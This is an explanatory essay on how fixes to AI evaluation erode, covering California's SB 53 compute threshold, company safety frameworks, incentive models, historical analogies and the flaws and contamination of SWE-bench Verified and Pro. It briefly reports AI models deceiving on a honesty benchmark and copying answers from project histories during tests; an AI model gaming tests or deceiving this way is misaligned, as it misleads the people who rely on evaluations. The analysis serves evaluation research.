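# Why One-Off Fixes to AI Evaluation Practice Erode, and Which Changes Have Lasted

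## What counts as a fix, and what counts as erosion

Researchers, companies and legislators have repeatedly fixed the methods and rules of AI evaluation, which means testing AI systems and reporting the results, but many of those fixes have since weakened. For example, in September 2025 California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Nobody had repealed or broken the law, but its threshold had stayed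 the same while developers learned to build stronger models with less computation.

### The parts of AI evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It might count how many of several hundred programming problems a model solves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on one benchmark, which asks AI systems to reproduce existing results, went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. At saturation, the best systems score so near the top that the benchmark no longer separates them. Scores also depend on test conditions that the score doesn't show. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the whole field appears to move.

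Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A model card is an older, shorter version. Companies began publishing both voluntarily. For models above the law's threshold, California now requires developers to publish the release date, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a few other basics. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can comply by including all this in a system card.

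A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make a biological weapon. It tests whether a model is getting close to that threshold and commits to particular safeguards if it is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development.

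People outside the company may test the model too. The closest arrangement now in use is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic adopted this voluntarily in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), asked for legislation that would include it.

### One-off fixes and structural changes

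A one-off fix is a correction adopted once, without giving anyone the duty, money and power to maintain it. A typical example is a cleaned test set such as SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that human reviewers screened for faulty tasks. A structural change alters who evaluates, who pays, what people must record or who can impose penalties, and it keeps working without relying on people's continued goodwill.

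These are the ends of a scale, and most arrangements lie somewhere along it. A rough way to place one is to ask what would happen if the people who adopted it lost interest or left. A cleaned test set would age because nobody would update it. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sits a little further along. Anthropic (2023) describes it as voluntary, but posts each new version with a marked-up comparison against the old one. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Outsiders can see every change, but they cannot block any. Embedded evaluators look more structural because they change who evaluates, but the arrangement still depends on goodwill for now. Anthropic invited them in, and Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures first steps that it hopes to formalize.

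SB 53 is closer to the structural end. It creates a legal duty, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, and large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. The California Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions annually and may recommend updates, according to an article in the National Law Review. But companies still write the substance of the frameworks they must follow, and the 10²⁶ figure is a one-off choice that stays in force until legislators amend it.

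### Four routes of erosion

Erosion means that a fix gives less protection than it once did. The most obvious form is formal repeal by whoever made the rule. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if required safeguards were not ready.

Non-compliance means breaking a rule that is still in force. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time.

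A workaround follows some reading of a rule without providing the protection the rule was meant to provide. OpenAI rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which appeared to trigger extra safeguards under its framework. It then argued that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher cites two outside commentators who thought the wording was clear and OpenAI's reading was wrong. If they are right, OpenAI broke the rule rather than working around it. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released, so whether something is a workaround or a breach is often a matter of opinion.

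The remaining route is drift, in which the rule stays the same while its surroundings change. The term comes from political science. *Three routes to pension reform* (2010) describes failing to adapt a programme to changes in society as one of the easiest ways to change it, and cites the political scientist Jacob Hacker, who contrasts such creeping change with outright abolition. Drift can happen without anyone being at fault, and it is hard to notice because there is no vote, breach or announcement to report.

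California's threshold seems to be a fairly clear example. The statute counts computation from fine-tuning and other later training as well as from the original run, and so does Anthropic's figure, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The two numbers are therefore comparable. The disclosure covers "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest may have exceeded the threshold. McCandlish also said publicly, IT之家 reported, that relying on the threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish expects would cover more of the company's own models.

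### Two things that resemble erosion

Some fixes never worked, so they could not erode. A fix belongs in this group if it would not have given the protection its makers claimed even with every party complying in full on the day it was adopted. One of Gallagher's complaints about SB 53 is that its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter OpenAI, whose valuation was $730 billion. If the penalty is too small now, it was almost certainly too small when the governor signed the bill.

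The compute threshold is hard to classify. It was partly defective from the start if developers could already train highly capable models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in September 2025, but it drifted if they learned to do so afterwards. McCandlish's view that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms favours drift. But AI companies usually keep their training computation secret, and Anthropic's disclosure concerns models from 2026, so outsiders cannot say what share of the strongest models the threshold caught when the law passed.

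A justified revision can also look like erosion, but it changes a rule in a way that serves the rule's original purpose better than keeping it would. The test is whether the new rule serves the purpose its makers stated at adoption better than the old one does under present conditions. Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁵ would probably pass, because legislators would be changing the number to keep covering the models they set out to cover. Leaving it alone would do more damage to that purpose. An edited text is therefore not by itself evidence of erosion, and all twelve companies in METR's survey provide for updates to their own policies.

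The test gets harder to apply when the party revising the rule also gains from the revision. It then helps to ask whether the change came just as the rule was about to disadvantage that party, and whether a safeguard of similar strength replaced the old one. The California Legislature has made the first step easier by requiring a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives critics a text to examine, but the clause sets no standard for the justification, so it doesn't settle whether the developer or its critics are right.

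### The evidence a claim of erosion needs

Public policy scholars have had trouble proving drift. In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) observed that conceptual work on drift and similar processes had not yielded clear empirical indicators. A sound claim of drift in AI evaluation needs a baseline from before the supposed decline, with the same measure and the same set of parties at both dates.

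The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes fairly close to this standard. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of seven experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. The July 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four fell, three stayed the same and one, Meta, rose, which is some evidence of decline. But the new indicators concern safety incidents and military use, and either could lower a company's grade without any change in its conduct. The index also added the French developer Mistral, which placed last. The eight returning companies average 1.39 out of 4.3, and including Mistral lowers the average to 1.27. Comparing 1.27 with the previous edition's average would therefore count Mistral's addition as a decline in safety practices.

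Who does the grading also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* presented the index as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode. It also noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns.

A narrower finding in the index is more secure, namely that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or voided a pledge to pause. Anyone can check this by comparing the old text with the new, since the companies are the same and the baseline is in writing. But a company can act more or less cautiously than its written pledge requires. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although it had dropped its pause commitment months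 before.

Stable measures in this field become less sensitive as models improve. METR tests how long a task an AI model can complete. Anthropic recounts that for one 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. The computing caps that AISI studied pose a similar problem, since a cap that was once generous may now lead evaluators to understate what a model can do. Replacing an old test restores sensitivity but loses the comparison with earlier years. The usual remedy is to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, which doubles the work.

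### Why the well-known cases mislead

Failed fixes attract more attention than successful ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that institutions adopt 100 fixes and 30 of them fail. If observers write up nine in ten of the failures and one in ten of the successes, the literature will contain 27 failures and 7 successes. A reader would conclude that about 79% of fixes fail, when the true figure is 30%. Gallagher's cases come from the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them. Such a tracker is good for finding breaches, but it cannot show how many commitments companies kept.

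Erosion can also be undercounted. Drift gives journalists no event to cover, and a company that skips a test has no reason to announce it. The threshold in SB 53 had been in force for months before Anthropic published the fact that revealed the gap. Because of these biases in both directions, a list of famous failures can show how fixes erode but is a poor guide to how often they do. To estimate frequency, a researcher would have to list every fix adopted in some period and follow all of them, including those that drew little attention.

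### Drug trials and credit ratings as comparisons

Two older fields, drug trials and credit rating, come nearer to allowing that. Drug companies test their own products and report the results, and where the law sets a deadline for reporting, anyone with access to the register can count the unreported trials. In credit rating, the seller of a bond usually pays the agency that rates it, an arrangement called issuer-pays, and investors eventually learn whether the bond defaulted. As in AI evaluation, a central difficulty in both fields is that the party with the most to gain from a good result can influence the test or the report. Both fields have also been through several rounds of reform over decades, with enough trials and bonds for meaningful statistics, whereas the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies.

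AI differs from medicine first in how fast it changes. A drug is the same compound when a regulator re-examines it five years later, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. One gauge of this speed is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw language model compresses text, where lower is better (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A rule that would take a decade to become outdated in medicine may become outdated in AI in a year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers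 who act early may entrench ineffective policies and those who wait may leave society exposed.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of harm, like deaths and side effects in medicine or defaults in credit rating. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. That definition works as a trigger for legal duties but is nearly useless for judging evaluation practice, because such incidents are so rare that a year without one is little evidence of whether testing got better or worse. The Future of Life Institute added its indicator for major safety incidents only in 2026. Researchers can therefore usually establish whether a company published a report or kept a promise, but much less often whether that made anyone safer. So the older fields are a better guide to how people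 respond to a testing or reporting rule than to how much harm such a rule would prevent in AI.

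## Why the reasons to comply weaken after a fix is adopted

How a company responds to a testing or reporting rule depends partly on what it gains and loses by following it. Those gains and losses can change after adoption even if nobody touches the rule. A party has reason to keep complying as long as

pF + R ≥ c + L

Here p is the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach and F is the penalty, so complying avoids an expected penalty of pF. It also earns a reputational reward, R. But complying has a direct cost, c, such as staff time and computing for safety tests, and it loses business, L, to rivals who do not comply.

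### A worked example

Suppose a new rule requires an AI company to run certain safety tests before each release. The numbers are invented and could stand for millions of dollars a year. At adoption, p is 0.1, F is 20, R is 6, c is 3 and L is 2. The public then loses interest, and R halves each year, reaching 0.75 after three years. Over the same period, rivals that skip the tests win more customers, and L rises to 5.

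| | pF | R | pF + R | c | L | c + L | Reason to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Three years later | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 3 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Three years later, with p raised to 0.5 | 10 | 0.75 | 10.75 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Yes |

The company loses its reason to comply even though the rule, the penalty and the cost of the tests have not changed. The main cause is fading reputation, because if only L had risen, the two sides would have been equal at 8 and the company would just barely have kept complying. Raising p to 0.5 restores compliance, though anything above about 0.36 would be enough.

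For large AI developers, the expected fine, pF, may be tiny even if detection is certain, as with SB 53's low maximum penalty. Their incentive to comply then has to come mostly from reputation, which is the term most likely to fade.

### How one departure leads to others

L depends on what rivals do, so one company's decision changes the calculation for the others. Suppose five companies, A to E, are subject to the rule, and each has the adoption-year figures for everything except reputation, R. With those figures, a company has reason to comply only if its R is at least 3. R is 2.5 for A, 3.5 for B, 4.5 for C, 5.5 for D and 8 for E, and each company that stops complying takes business worth 1 from every company that continues.

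A's reward of 2.5 is too small, so A stops complying. That raises L from 2 to 3 for the others. B now needs a reward of 4 but has only 3.5, so B stops too. C and D then stop for the same reason, which leaves only E. If A's reward had been 3, all five would have kept complying.

Four of five companies can therefore abandon a rule that only one of them found unattractive at first. An enforcer with a small budget would do best to start with the least willing company. The case for dropping a pause commitment when rivals will not pause also depends on L.

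### Attention fades while opponents stay organized

The legal scholar John Coffee has described why the other side of the inequality shrinks. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he argues that American financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve". Investors are scattered and poorly organized, while the financial industry is cohesive and well funded, so in ordinary years the industry has more influence over the rules. After a crash, some politicians find it worthwhile to organize investors themselves, and they get a reform passed. Once the crisis is over, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee traces this pattern in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, and in the later Dodd-Frank Act.

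If Coffee is right, the worked example is too optimistic, because it holds p constant. If p halved each year along with R, then after three years the left-hand side would be 1 instead of 2.75.

Coffee adds that rules against systemic risk, the risk that the whole financial system collapses, have especially few defenders. Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but they may side with the industry on these rules because limiting risk can limit lending and jobs. AI safety testing could face a similar problem, since its benefits are spread across the public and its costs fall on a few companies.

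Other scholars think that laws passed after a crash are badly made and that legislators are right to trim them. Coffee accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but replies that these usually disappear quickly in the later part of the cycle. Some of the downswing is therefore justified revision, and a critic has to look at which provisions legislators removed before calling it erosion.

The curve also fits some cases better than others. Coffee (2018) found that American regulation had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012. But James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared banking with asset management from 2008 to 2018 and found that the strictness of reform varied between sectors as well as over time. Both sectors went through the same crisis, so fading attention alone cannot explain the difference. James attributes it partly to regulators' ideas about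 what financial regulation is for.

### Complying on paper

Besides complying or refusing, the company can adopt the outward form of a rule and leave its work unchanged. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) called this separation of formal structure from daily activity "decoupling". They argued that organizations adopt many offices, policies and procedures because outsiders consider them proper, whether or not they help with the work. Where the formal rules get in the way, staff appear to follow them but work around them.

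Decoupling lasts only if nobody inspects the work too closely. Meyer and Rowan observed that decoupled organizations keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, tried to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies tend to take credentials at face value, because this is easier and more stable than inspecting. None of this requires fraud, and Meyer and Rowan thought many of the people involved acted in good faith.

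They expected less decoupling where customers can easily judge the product. AI safety testing is hard to judge from outside, partly because the field has no agreed measure of harm, so decoupling seems likely there.

In the adoption year, full compliance brings 6 in reputation and costs 5, for a net gain of 1, while open refusal brings an expected penalty of 2. If paper compliance costs only 1, loses no business, earns the full 6 in reputation and carries the same expected penalty of 2, its net gain is 3, the best of the three. A rule can therefore satisfy the inequality on the day it is adopted and still produce only paper compliance. With these figures, full compliance becomes the best choice only when p rises above 0.2.

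### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and in 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes covered more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to cut its emissions. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. In the programme's first decade the association required no outside verification and expelled nobody for falling short.

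In the inequality, pF was close to zero. Reputation was also a weak incentive for any single company. Lenox (2004) pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry is often harmed when self-regulation fails. A company can then benefit from the reputation that others earn, and only the part of R that it would itself lose gives it a reason to comply.

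King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked anyway. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their toxic emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

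Companies with high emissions for their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in the main estimates they improved more slowly. The evidence that they improved more slowly is fairly weak, because the difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That test had little data to draw on, since few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped.

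Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, so anyone who compared only members' emissions before and after Responsible Care could easily have credited the program with the decline. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than they had before, while members continued at their old pace.

Later research supports the finding on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They corrected for companies choosing whether to join the programme and found that members' plants had higher emissions than other plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) confirmed this result for the early years. They also found that the programme's move to third-party certification in 2005 did not change how fast members' emissions fell.

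That last result suggests that outside checks are not enough on their own. A probable reason is that the codes prescribed management practices, so an auditor could certify a plant whose emissions had not improved. An outside check raises p only for what it examines. The programme is still running after 35 years, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. A fix can therefore last for decades without its survival being much evidence of how well it protects.

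Accidents are an exception. Membership cut the likelihood of a plant accident by about 69%, or roughly three accidents per 100 plants a year, according to one estimate for 1988 to 2001 that also corrected for self-selection. An accident hurts the company that has it, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Companies may therefore have used the programme's advice where it served their own interests and neglected it elsewhere.

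King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that an earlier researcher had judged highly successful at reducing accident risk. The institute had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them, which kept L low. It could also turn to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and once the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The nuclear case is consistent with this, but it differs from the chemical case in several ways, so comparing them cannot establish that penalties made the difference.

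### When people stop noticing the breach

Penalties deter only people who know they are breaking a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, a case in which people seem not to have known. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan at first expected to find that managers had knowingly ignored the rules, but she found from the records that NASA had followed its decision procedures consistently. Engineers had kept repairing the O-ring problem, and the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

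In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven, after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how eroding O-rings and falling foam both came to seem normal, though the shuttle's design allowed for neither. When each problem first occurred, engineers judged that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and it flew again. With that precedent set, they took later incidents as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected, and each time the damage was worse, they widened the range they would accept.

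NASA's official classifications followed the same pattern. NASA closed the O-ring problem in its reporting system in the month before Challenger's last launch. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit part of a booster, but managers did not class the strike as an anomaly. They twice postponed the deadline for dealing with it, the second time until after Columbia's final flight.

One of NASA's own fixes made this easier. After Challenger, the agency introduced the label "in-family" for problems within its past experience, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. Foam strikes had become familiar, so they got less attention. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that managers had undone many of the other changes made after Challenger. For instance, they saved money by moving work to contractors while cutting the staff who oversaw those contractors.

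The same thing could happen in AI testing. A company might release a model that slightly exceeds a risk threshold, see no incident, and treat the next such result as normal. Raising F would do little to prevent this, because the staff would believe they were complying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the energy NASA had after the accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". It recommended a technical authority separate from the managers responsible for schedules and costs, and an independent safety organization.

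The two accidents are only partly independent evidence for the theory, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares them, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Both cases are also known because they ended in disaster. NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, over faults that could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle, such as damaged wiring. Normalization seems to have affected the problems that looked minor and kept recurring.

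### What the inequality leaves out

A company may also drop a test because it has learned that the test measures nothing useful, which would be a justified revision. Or it may learn to run the test more cheaply. If c in the worked example had fallen from 3 to 0.75 while L stayed at 2, the company would still have had just enough reason to comply after three years, even with its reputational reward almost gone. Responsible Care's founders hoped for this kind of learning, and the accident figures suggest that some occurred.

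Staff may also do the work because they believe in it. An engineer who thinks a safety test matters will often run it carefully even when nobody is checking, and that conviction need not weaken each year. But it depends on who works there, so a company can lose it through turnover or a change of leadership.

Finally, a rule can become a habit. In the 1990s the Clinton administration let federal employees use credit cards for small purchases instead of seeking three competing bids. Kamarck notes in *Reinventing Reform* that they were still doing so more than a decade later. The same reforms were also meant to encourage officials to take more risks, but that effort had stalled. Habits can also be harmful, as NASA's acceptance of foam strikes was.

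### Reforms that lasted

If the reasons to comply always faded, hardly any reform would last without constant effort. The political scientist Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, followed several American reforms after their adoption and found very different outcomes. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton initiative that included the purchasing reform, reviewed six of his cases:

| Reform | What happened by 2008 |
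|---|---|
| Tax Reform Act, 1986 | Eroded, with more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005 |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, 1988 | Repealed almost immediately |
| Farm subsidy reform, 1996 | Substantial subsidies returned by 2002 |
| Federal purchasing reform, 1990s | Partly lasted |
| Airline deregulation | Lasted |
| Emissions trading for acid rain | Lasted |

Six chosen cases cannot show how often reforms survive, but the two long-lived ones show that reforms do not always erode. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests and create a new one. Airline deregulation did this thoroughly. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and new airlines grew up that depended on open competition. Anyone who wanted to bring the old system back would have had to rebuild the agency and fight those airlines, which stood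 to lose business if the reform ended.

The 1986 tax reform, which removed special tax breaks to lower rates for millions of people, created no such group. Government Executive's *The Vulnerability of 'Reform'* (2010) reports a lecture in which Patashnik said the reform never built a strong enough constituency. Each new tax break had a keen sponsor and cost each taxpayer too little to provoke objections. The health insurance law of the 1980s failed instead because it made wealthier retirees pay for cover they already had, which immediately created organized opponents.

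In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) recommend that analysts consider, before a vote, both the self-reinforcing effects that would build support for a policy after its adoption and the self-undermining effects that would erode it. A designer of AI evaluation rules could ask who would lose money, work or standing if a particular test stopped. The answer may be nobody for a cleaned benchmark, but for a testing requirement it might include professional auditors, insurers that rely on the results, and developers that have already paid to comply and do not want their rivals excused.

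Such groups defend whatever benefits them, which may not be what the rule was for. Farm subsidies came back because groups like these benefited from them. Auditors who earn their living from a test might likewise defend it long after it stopped measuring anything important.

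## Benchmarks: how clean tests become contaminated or gamed

SWE-bench, which tests whether AI models can fix real software faults, is the best-documented case of a cleaned benchmark becoming unreliable. OpenAI helped repair it in 2024, abandoned the repaired version in February 2026 and recommended a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation later that year.

### How SWE-bench works, and the 2024 repair

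SWE-bench uses faults that were reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. For each task, a model receives the original report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that solves the problem. Two sets of tests then run on the changed code. One set fails on the old code and passes on correctly repaired code. The other passes both before and after the real fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model never sees the tests, and its change must pass all of them to get credit.

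The programmers who wrote those tests meant to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported bug was that the library ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a model had to produce a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see, so a good solution would almost certainly fail.

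OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers thought the tests might reject correct solutions in 61.1% of tasks and the task description was too vague in 38.3%, and some had both faults. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

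OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the repaired version, Verified. Some of that rise may have come from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

### The February 2026 audit

By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests required code details that the description didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it never mentioned. For example, one description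 covered a single fault, but the tests also covered two others.

The 59.4% figure applies only to those 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 kept failing them. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could get legitimately.

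OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had got into training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't name, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added that parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the top score had risen in six months.

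To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each of the three models reproduced the fix or the wording of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini produced both from a task's ID alone, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This is good evidence that the tasks leaked, but OpenAI gave examples rather than counts, so it doesn't show how much the leak raised any model's score.

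### The move to SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks from both public and private code. It chose Pro mainly because it found fewer and milder leaks when it questioned models in the same way, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

A LessWrong post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, appeared the day after the recommendation. Someone who had checked the whole set reported there that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and that Pro's maintainers had not replied when told about the problem.

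OpenAI audited Pro later in 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On Verified, the rise from GPT-4o's 33.2% to 80.9% had taken about eighteen months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks in Pro. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of Pro.

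The top score of 80.3% looks surprisingly high given that estimate. Some of the broken tasks are too lenient, about 4% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9% by the engineers'. The rest, around a quarter of the benchmark on either count, have tests or descriptions that tend to make correct work fail. A model that failed all of those would score at most about 77%. Models that score higher must sometimes guess the hidden requirements, infer them from nearby code or already have the answer.

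The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved history of changes. The models found these answers during the test instead of learning them in training, so this differs from contamination, and deleting benchmark questions from training data would not prevent it.

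### What decayed and what was faulty from the start

The flawed tests were in Verified on the day OpenAI released it. Three reviewers per task had missed them, so that part of the repair failed from the start rather than eroding. But the flaws came to matter more because models improved, which is a form of drift. When GPT-4o scored 33.2%, it also failed hundreds of sound tasks, so the flawed ones made little difference. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and as many as 82 of those could be flawed.

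SWE-bench Verified was never very secret, and it became less so over time. Its GitHub issues and their fixes were public before the benchmark existed, and OpenAI warned at the 2024 launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen them. People then used and discussed the benchmark widely, which gave later models more chances to learn it. A developer could even contaminate a model without downloading the benchmark, by training on the current version of Django, which includes some of the fixes.

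The 2024 screening required at least 5,097 separate ratings, and nobody was responsible for repeating it. OpenAI chose to look again after eighteen months, but its own models compete on these benchmarks. It gains by exposing tests that reject correct work, because they make its models look worse than they are. But it also acted against its own interests by reporting leaks in its models and withdrawing its own advice. That makes the audits fairly credible, but gives little reason to expect another.

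### Canary strings

In 2022 BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, introduced the canary string, a long random code added to the benchmark's files to help keep them out of training data. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete every document that contains it. Other benchmark makers adopted the idea, and many included BIG-bench's code in their own benchmarks so that a single search would catch both.

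The string does nothing unless the developer runs the search. A developer who skips it may get higher scores, and outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so the chance of punishment (p in the earlier inequality) is close to zero. The method also relies on everyone who copies a question copying the string too, and someone who posts a question and its answer on a forum probably won't.

Several models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce BIG-bench's string, so their developers evidently did not remove every document that contained it. This doesn't prove that the models trained on the test, because they could have learned the string from articles and code about evaluation that quote it. A model that cannot reproduce the string may still have trained on copies of the questions that lacked it. Getting a model to reproduce the questions or answers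 themselves, as OpenAI did, is much better evidence that it trained on the test.

Google does not use canary strings to filter the training data for its Gemini models. A Google employee with direct knowledge of the process has defended this, explaining that the company searches for the text of benchmark questions instead, which catches copies that lack the string. Searching for canary strings, however, can catch benchmarks the developer has never heard of, and the same employee would prefer to use both methods. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary string, and also recommends that benchmark makers password-protect their files.

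### Reworded copies

Both kinds of filter can miss a reworded question. This may have been a small gap in early work on language models, but training sets are now thousands of times larger. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data.

The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. They used these embeddings to compare benchmark questions with all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. Another language model then judged whether any of the 100 closest matches for each question was a semantic duplicate, meaning a text with equivalent content in different words.

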